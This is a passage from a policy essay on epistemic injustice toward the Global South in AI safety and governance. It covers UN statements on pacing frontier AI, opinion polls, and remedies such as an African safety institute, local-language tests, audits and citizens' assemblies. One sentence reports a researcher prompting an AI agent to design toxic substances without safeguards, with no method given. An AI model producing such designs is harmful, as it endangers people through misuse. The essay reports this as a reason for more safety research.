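AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Debate in New York in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his country took calls to pace frontier AI development seriously, but added that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). According to Geo News's *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he said that humans must control the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. But he objected to a few countries or companies setting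 the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, which could turn safety into "a strategy of technological exclusion", in Geo News's paraphrase.

Whether pacing has this effect depends on whom it slows. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of ability and gains 20 points a year, while the best Pakistani model scores 60 and gains 10. The gap is 40 points today.

| Rule for the next year | American model | Pakistani model | Gap |
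|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Only the leaders stop | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Leaders continue, others lose access to chips | 120 | 60 | 60 |

A pause that applies only to the leaders would help Pakistan catch up, and even a one-year pause for everyone would leave it closer than no pause. Dar's warning applies best to the last rule, or to a general pause that became permanent. The example leaves out some advantages of being ahead. A company that stops training can keep selling its existing model, and if Pakistani developers build on models that the leaders release, they slow down when the leaders do.

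The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for the permanent version. It accepted five countries as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined. Many governments consider the treaty unfair, but it probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its builders say, restricting access might be worthwhile, and the dispute would be over who controls it and what the excluded countries get in return.

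Xinhua reports that Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI. With access to these systems, Pakistan's own experts could check whether a restriction was necessary. If only a few governments had access, Pakistan would have to rely on their judgment, and the restriction would add a distributive epistemic injustice to the economic disadvantage. The United States opposes letting a world body decide such matters. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

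Other Southern governments took different positions. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for AI rules that every state had a chance to shape. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

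Nigeria came closest to the attitude that Abungu and colleagues had worried about three years earlier. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," it told the UN General Assembly (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). It compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. For a country that badly needs surgeons, this is a fair reminder that delay could also do harm. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, because a knife cannot act on its own.

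### What people in the South tell pollsters

Governments and researchers claim to speak for people who have rarely had a chance to comment on superintelligence, though several large polls have asked them about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. Interviews were face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, so people without a phone or internet access could take part.

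Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19% of people in India were more concerned, compared with half of Americans. But about half of Brazilians were also more concerned, and IT-Online reports that "more excited" was not the most common answer in any of the countries. Nigeria was one of those countries, and its government sounded more confident in New York than its citizens had in the survey.

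Between November 2024 and January 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed, mostly by telephone, about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including Bangladesh, Comoros, Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than six in ten people in developing countries trusted AI systems to serve society's best interests, according to The Star's *Study: Trust in AI strongest in China, low-income nations* (2025).

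Stuff reports that nearly 80% of respondents to a 2026 survey expected AI to improve education and learning. The charity Restless Development, working with universities in Uganda and Britain, surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. These hopes fit Bangladesh's request for access better than O'Sullivan's picture of AI, but the overall percentage is weak evidence about a small group such as content moderators, who may have suffered a great deal.

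Small differences in the wording of survey questions can change how optimistic a region appears to be about AI. GZERO Media reports that 56% of people in Latin America say using AI products and services excites them. This seems to conflict with Pew's result for Brazil, but someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what her employer will do with one. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) describes South-East Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI, and reports that over 80% of people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand expect it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. That share could include people who expect the change to be bad, such as translators who expect to lose their jobs.

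Polling on concerns about the future extends beyond rich countries. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, about their top concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third included AI development, more than chose immigration or energy security. This figure combines all 15 countries, so it does not show how worried Nigerians or Vietnamese are.

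Abungu and colleagues' 2024 paper lists high trust in technology among the South's vulnerabilities, and the UNDP result could support that claim. But trust can also rest on good evidence. A Kenyan trader whose mobile-money account has worked for ten years has sound reasons to trust her phone, and dismissing her opinion as naive would be a case of credibility deficit. Her experience gives her much less reason to trust a system that no one has built yet.

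Many of the people polled also know little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard a lot about it, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Their answers are still good evidence of what they hope for, but weak evidence of what they would think about losing control of AI if someone explained the idea to them.

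None of these questions was about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* covers it and reports that two-thirds of adults worry that advanced AI is likely to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards, but the survey included only people living in the United States. We therefore cannot tell from these polls whether Pakistanis share Dar's fear of gatekeeping or whether Kenyans share Abungu's fear of catastrophe. To find out, a pollster could explain the risks and benefits to half of the respondents in both countries, then ask all of them whether they would wait two more years for new medicines in return for a lower chance of losing control of AI.

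## Proposed remedies and what each would repair

Suppose the chair who passed over Halima's question about the future later realises that this was unfair and resolves to listen better. Fricker's own remedy starts with individual hearers like the chair. A hearer with the virtue of testimonial justice notices when prejudice may have lowered her opinion of a speaker, and raises it to compensate. If she cannot tell how far to raise it, she can look for more evidence before judging. The chair could have rung another clinic and asked whether its junior nurses had also stopped questioning the chatbot. Fricker describes a similar virtue for hermeneutical injustice. A hearer with this virtue who finds a speaker hard to follow considers that the right words may not exist yet.

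### Fairer hearers or fairer institutions

Sherman argues in *There's No Justice* that pursuing a virtue is not the solution to epistemic injustice. One reason to doubt this remedy is that prejudiced judgements rarely feel prejudiced to the people who make them, so a chair who sincerely thinks nurses have little to say about the future would see nothing to correct.

In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) grants that individual virtue matters but asks what justice would require of the systems through which people gather and assess testimony. In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, Christman (2012) describes three areas where Anderson thinks better listening would do little good. The first is unequal access to markers of credibility, such as degrees. A hearer can rely on these markers innocently because they do carry information, but unequal schooling means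 that only some people get the chance to earn them. The second is ethnocentrism, the habit of favouring one's own group, which can do harm across a whole profession even when it is harmless between two people. The third is "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who spend time together to see things alike, which makes an outsider's view look odd.

All three fit what is known about recruitment in AI safety. A recruiter who favours applicants her friends can vouch for would probably still do so after a course on prejudice, because checking strangers would take just as long. Anderson proposes integrating the people and institutions engaged in inquiry, so that fewer applicants are strangers. Fricker has since credited Anderson with extending testimonial injustice from exchanges between people to structures, in the programme of the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic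 Injustice*.

Christman agrees with Anderson but adds that structural remedies need support from individuals. In the United States, many white people never accepted the reasons for affirmative action, and their resentment weakened it. Staff at a safety institute could likewise ignore a Nigerian adviser's reports if they regard her as a political appointment.

Christman also sees a difficulty with hermeneutical injustice. When people say that existing concepts fail them, nobody can be sure in advance whether they have found a real gap or are pleading for special treatment. An institute therefore can't promise to adopt every new category of harm someone proposes, but it could promise to consider each one and publish its reasons for accepting or refusing it. Halima would then know whether the staff had rejected her heading for errors in Hausa because it duplicated another or because they did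 not care.

### Reserved seats and regional quotas

A reserved seat guarantees a region or group a place on a governance body. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which balances its members by region, shows that this is feasible. But *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, gives three possible reasons why Southern governments miss AI summits: nobody invited them, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda had little to do with their concerns. A reserved seat guarantees only the invitation. If governments still do not come, Podar and colleagues suggest consulting them afterwards about the summit's resolutions and the next agenda.

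Some of the best evidence on quotas comes from Indian villages. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women, and some states choose the villages at random, which allows a fair comparison. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in 2004 that women heads invested more in what women had asked for, such as drinking water. In 2009 Lori Beaman and colleagues reported an experiment in which villagers judged a leader's speech, read by a man to some listeners and by a woman to others. Men judged the woman less effective in villages that had never had a woman head, but this bias had disappeared in villages that had.

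This is close to a direct test of testimonial injustice, and it suggests that a structural remedy can make hearers fairer, as Fricker wanted. However, an Indian village head has a budget and can build a well, while one adviser among forty has no budget or veto, so the adviser's colleagues may never see her decide anything.

Kenya's place in the international network of AI safety institutes shows that a member can still be left out of much of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint tests, two of which Kenya joined. In the first of those two, Kenyan staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili (Swahili). In the second, on AI agents, they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. This gave Kenya more influence over the content, but the lead institutes ran its tasks and supplied the scoring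 tools. Of the four non-lead institutes that had a substantial part in the design, only Kenya's has no record of running the models.

Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and do not describe it as an epistemic injustice. Poverty cannot fully explain it, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the three tests either. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run them. It would be reasonable to call this participatory injustice if Kenya asked and the leads refused, but the arrangement itself was not unjust if Kenya preferred to spend its few specialists' time on writing tasks.

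Elite capture is also a problem for reserved seats. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in the essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. People usually need schooling, money or connections to get into policy discussions, so whoever gets in may know little about what the group's worst-off members have been through. Deference also excuses everyone else from working out whether that person is right.

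Suppose a summit reserves a seat for Kenya, and the owner of a data-labelling company gets it. When the discussion turns to the trauma of content moderators, the other delegates defer to her as the Kenyan in the room. They think they are listening to the people affected, but she employs moderators and would have to pay for their counselling.

Táíwò would rather judge politics by what it builds and changes, and cites the Flint residents who worked with outside scientists as an example. By this standard, summit organizers should decide what they need to learn before choosing whom to invite. A summit on moderators' trauma needs a moderator and a psychiatrist, and the company's owner can speak about costs.

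### An African safety institute

Orembo thinks Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, not just representation in existing ones, and proposes a regional safety institute operating through the African Union. The institute would pool scarce experts and include civil society groups, because these groups often encounter harms before they appear in any official report.

The financial case for pooling is strong. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the new safety institutes have an average budget of $10 million. Giving each of the African Union's 55 members an institute of that size would cost $550 million, presumably every year. If the members shared one instead and split the bill equally, each would pay less than $200,000. A shared institute would need more than $10 million to cover a continent, but even at $100 million it would cost less than a fifth as much as 55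 separate ones.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, make a similar proposal as part of a five-point plan. The institute they propose would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They justify it by appeal to risk and sovereignty, but it would mainly repair distributive epistemic injustice, because a researcher in Kampala could get tools, colleagues and a salary without first having to persuade a donor in California.

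The institute could study more than the harms from ordinary software. At a webinar on the plan, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent to design toxic substances without safeguards, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. Akogo warned that people with little technical expertise could misuse such systems. An African institute that studied only welfare software would exclude this kind of research on catastrophic risk.

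Segun and colleagues found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, and no dedicated safety institute on the continent. Kenya now has an institute, which Adan and colleagues credit with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, though they found no public record of dedicated computing power. Non-governmental groups are also producing assessments. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* mentions a July 2026 preview of a Global South AI Safety Report from a network for trustworthy AI.

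A continental institute could duplicate what these bodies do, and small governments already struggle to follow every AI forum. The institute would be easier to defend if it took over work that members would otherwise do separately, such as negotiating with developers for access to models. Orembo points out that even the existing institutes get access through voluntary arrangements. A developer is more likely to answer a joint request from 55 countries than a request from Malawi alone.

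The institute may find it harder to stay independent of its own members. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping to arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would abuse them. If Uganda's government helped to choose the institute's director, the director might avoid testing those cameras. Rules could reduce this risk, for example by giving the director a fixed term and letting civil society groups request an investigation. If an offended government withheld money, foreign donors could replace it, but they would then gain influence over the institute too.

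### The rest of the African plan

The other four points of the plan address different faults. Segun and colleagues want African governments to base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected. Someone would then be obliged to hear the families who lost their welfare payments. The proposal would partly remedy testimonial injustice, but it would mostly remedy a lack of power, since an official can believe a family and still have no authority to restore its payments.

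They also want to teach the public about AI, in schools and through free online courses in several languages. This could help with hermeneutical injustice. The Nairobi trader whose bank refused her a loan could then ask how it calculated her score. But if the course only teaches concepts from abroad, traders will understand the bank's vocabulary without having helped to form it. A better course would let them suggest missing concepts.

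A third proposal is an early warning system that detects deepfakes and disinformation in real time, supported by benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. It is needed because most safety tools miss incendiary posts in languages such as Oromo. But software that finds such posts can also find criticism of a president. Segun and colleagues expect the authorities to act on the warnings, which conflicts with their own human rights approach unless a court or another independent body controls what officials may do with a warning.

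The last proposal is an annual forum of the African Union with a mandate of at least ten years. The Union's AI strategy already calls for a yearly conference, but the forum would do more, including reporting annually on incidents and bargaining collectively with technology companies. Ten years is long enough for delegates to find out whether a company kept its promises. However, the forum would add another meeting to full schedules and could repeat what its members already say in Geneva.

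### Safety tests in local languages and settings

Most local testing projects begin by translating an English benchmark, which is fast and makes results comparable. But a translated benchmark still reflects its original writers' idea of what could go wrong. It might test whether a chatbot recommends too much paracetamol but omit a herbal remedy that patients in Kano take alongside it. Local testers therefore need to write some questions from scratch, which would also address contributory injustice because the test would then include their concepts.

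Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computers, money and models. Where outsiders controlled both the design and the resources, African participants had little or no independence. Where Africans designed the work but depended on others' resources, their independence was at most partial. Only Sunbird AI's speech recognition work in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African language project, had high independence, and both teams controlled their design and resources. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but the finding that control over design alone was never enough is new information.

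The cost of computing was not always the obstacle. Sunbird's study of how much data a system needs used about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. A study led from Barcelona used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Its African co-authors received credit for collecting images, and none took part in the design or analysis. More computing power would not have changed that, but training and a different agreement between the partners might have.

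Local tests can also fail if the scoring is poor. In the joint test of AI agents, the automated judge was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on it might report that an agent is safe in Kiswahili only because the judge missed its errors. Native speakers need to check a sample of the judge's decisions and have the authority to overrule them.

This checking takes time, and relying on volunteers for it limited SAfriSenti's size. A nurse might need five minutes to check each of the 300 chatbot answers suggested earlier, or 25 hours in all. If two nurses check every answer independently, the total is 50 hours for one language and 1,250 hours for 25 languages. At $10 an hour, wages would come to $12,500, or $50,000 a year if the check is repeated for four new models annually. These sums are small enough that a safety institute has no good excuse for asking nurses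 to work unpaid.

Continuity is the harder problem, because all twelve projects ran on temporary resources such as grants or free cloud credits, and one benchmark depended on five separate short-term sources. None of the five projects that measured models' capabilities documented access to a company's model before its release, so their evidence came after the company had decided to sell it. A contract that gave local testers a few weeks with each new model before release would let the developer correct errors, such as a wrong dose in a Hausa answer, before any patient read them.

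### Audits as a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits on a lack of funded demand, so they want funders to attach conditions to their grants and loans. The conditions would require an independent evaluation of each system from design through use, in proportion to the system's power over people and paid for from the deployment budget. The contract, signed before anyone knew the findings, would require their publication. If these conditions worked, they would repair a distributive injustice by producing evidence about people whom researchers have neglected.

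One audit shows the benefit of publishing results. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, to examine Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. In records from one hospital, 67.9% of the system's alerts about men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women of the same age. The system was also more likely to miss young women who were getting worse. Hospital staff can use these findings because the audit is public, but two of Eticas's other audits in Latin America remain unpublished.

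Medical research offers some evidence that conditions on publication can change researchers' behaviour. In 2005 leading journals began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but researchers who must name their main outcome in advance have less freedom to pick a flattering one later.

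Weak conditions can also achieve little. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of the hiring algorithms they use, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. A development bank has more leverage than the city because it can withhold the next payment.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in this proposal, since a rule requiring audits would bring auditors more work. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in international development, and know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. If these funders spent 2% of that on audits costing $50,000 each, they would pay for 140 to 240 audits a year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty in the past decade. Most auditing firms are in rich countries, so introducing the rule suddenly could send nearly all the money there.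 Galdon Clavell and Magaard want auditing capacity in the regions where the systems run, which suggests introducing the rule gradually and pairing foreign auditors with local ones.

A full audit would also cost more than some grants, but a cheaper form exists for small projects. Eticas worked with the German development agency GIZ on thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and found something to improve in every system. The developers cooperated willingly but got no certificate, contract or further funding for acting on the advice. Funders could reward developers who act on it. They should also pay the patients and farmers whom auditors interview, because otherwise the people with the least money would subsidise the audit.

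### Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

Most governments that want the public's opinion on AI publish a document and invite comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations, which drew 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Relative to population, Colombians responded slightly more often than Americans, so low participation is not a problem particular to the Global South. But 42 of Colombia's 73 responses came from academia, three from civil society organisations and only one from a private individual.

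Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the three governments acted on the comments. They use a scale of participation that runs from informing the public, through consulting, involving and collaborating, to letting the public decide. Consultation without power can be worse than none if people who write to a ministry and hear nothing become less willing to speak next time and smother their own testimony.

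A citizens' assembly is meant to avoid both problems. As *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the members match the population in traits such as age, sex and income. About 100 people may deliberate over some 20 days. An assembly reduces elite capture because nobody needs a reputation or an invitation from a friend to be chosen. It could also address hermeneutical marginalisation if members help set the questions.

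The method already works across borders. A global assembly on climate and food had 105 members, who were due to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Members worked in time-zone groups, with support from local organisations. The sessions add up to 42 hours per member, about a week's work, which a street trader can't give up unless someone replaces her earnings.

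Random selection brings in ordinary people but often misses those with rare experience. A random sample of 105 people has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵) of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of humanity, and about a 10% chance if the group makes up 0.1%. Content moderators are much rarer than that, so an assembly on AI would have to call some as witnesses.

For AI, the plans are further along than the results. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking community assemblies to international bodies. A "docking point" would connect the two (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Supporters include groups from India and Uganda. The organisers were still seeking money for local dialogues in May 2026 (Connected by Data, *Citizens' Track on AI Update*, 2026) and were still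 designing a toolkit for assemblies in September (Citizens' Track on AI).

Companies have moved faster. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative forum on chatbots that included Brazilians as well as Americans, Germans and Spaniards, but Meta decided what to do with their answers. Taiwan offers a better example of influence on government, though it is too rich to be in the Global South by most definitions. In 2024 its digital ministry asked an assembly of about 450 randomly chosen people what to do about deepfake adverts, and parliament passed a law against online fraud within months. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have had more effect on the law's content than on the decision to pass one.

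*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast developers should advance. This suits questions of value, such as whether to delay new medicines for the sake of safety. Forecasters have no special authority over that choice, although members would need them to explain the risks. Independence would protect the assembly from pressure but would also mean nobody had to follow its recommendations. Before it met, the organisers could ask governments and developers to promise to answer each recommendation publicly within a fixed time.

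### Epistemic sovereignty

*From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice* (Mdhlane and Masisi, 2026) argues that supposedly neutral AI ethics frameworks reproduce epistemic injustice when governments apply them uncritically in the Global South, which supplies data and serves as a testing ground but has little control over design. It proposes "epistemic sovereignty", which it calls a "normative and political horizon", so the remedy is a general aim rather than a plan for a particular institution. In practice, it would presumably mean that Southern societies decide which concepts, standards and evidence govern AI where they live, which would address hermeneutical marginalisation and contributory injustice.

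The word "sovereignty" usually refers to the authority of states. A government could invoke epistemic sovereignty to turn away a foreign auditor who wants to inspect its welfare software, or to decide what counts as Indigenous knowledge without asking Indigenous people. Te Mana Raraunga, the New Zealand organisation mentioned earlier, instead gives authority over data to a people. Anyone proposing epistemic sovereignty would have to specify who decides when a people and its government disagree.

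It would also have to say how local standards fit with international ones. If each African country required a different safety test, a developer might run them all or decide that the smaller markets were not worth the trouble. Too little coordination can also hurt poor countries. Podar and colleagues recall that in the 1980s rich countries shipped toxic waste to countries with weaker environmental laws, which led to the Basel Convention, an international agreement on hazardous waste.

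Some standards can be the same everywhere. A safe dose of paracetamol for a child of a given weight is the same in Kano and Leeds, but the right moment to send a feverish child to hospital may differ, because malaria is common in Kano and the hospital may be a day's journey from a village. Countries could therefore share a form for reporting errors and a list of dangerous capabilities, and let local health workers set the rules that depend on local conditions.

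Larger powers may already have written the shared part of the rules before small states can contribute. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) counts four competing approaches to AI governance on offer within a fortnight in July 2026: the UN's Dialogue, a Chinese-led cooperation body, an American-led alliance on chips and minerals, and an industry-financed American standards body proposed by the head of Google DeepMind. A government with few specialists may feel that it can only choose whose rules to adopt. Its best chance of writing some of its own is to pool its specialists with its neighbours', as Orembo suggests, giving up a little national sovereignty for greater collective influence.

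### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy needs its own measure of success, because almost any remedy would look good if judged by the number of participants. Opinion surveys can help. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), only 10% of respondents were highly confident that AI policies in their country or workplace were inclusive, and a later survey could show whether that has changed. But a good publicity campaign alone could raise that figure, so the indicators below mostly concern what institutions do.

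| Remedy | Fault it would repair | Indicator of success | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fairer hearers | Testimonial injustice | Reviewers rate the same study equally whichever country it names | Untested in AI safety; people rarely notice their own prejudice |
| Reserved seats | Exclusion from agendas and decisions | Members from the South add subjects to the agenda and get written replies | Worked in Indian villages, where the seat came with power; Kenya gained a share in design |
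| African safety institute | Distributive epistemic injustice | It repeats its own tests and publishes results that member governments dislike | Kenya has an institute; a continental one is still a proposal |
| Public education about AI | Hermeneutical injustice | People who are refused a loan can identify and challenge the score | Part of the African plan, with no results yet |
| Local safety tests | Contributory injustice and missing evidence | Developers fix errors that local testers find before release | Several African projects, all with time-limited resources |
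| Audits required by funders | Distributive epistemic injustice | The share of funded systems with a published audit | Audits find faults, but no major funder is known to require them |
| Citizens' assemblies | Hermeneutical marginalisation | Decision-makers answer every recommendation and adopt some | Established on other subjects; the global AI version is still in preparation |
| Epistemic sovereignty | Hermeneutical marginalisation and contributory injustice | Developers use standards that Southern communities helped to write | An aim without a working model |
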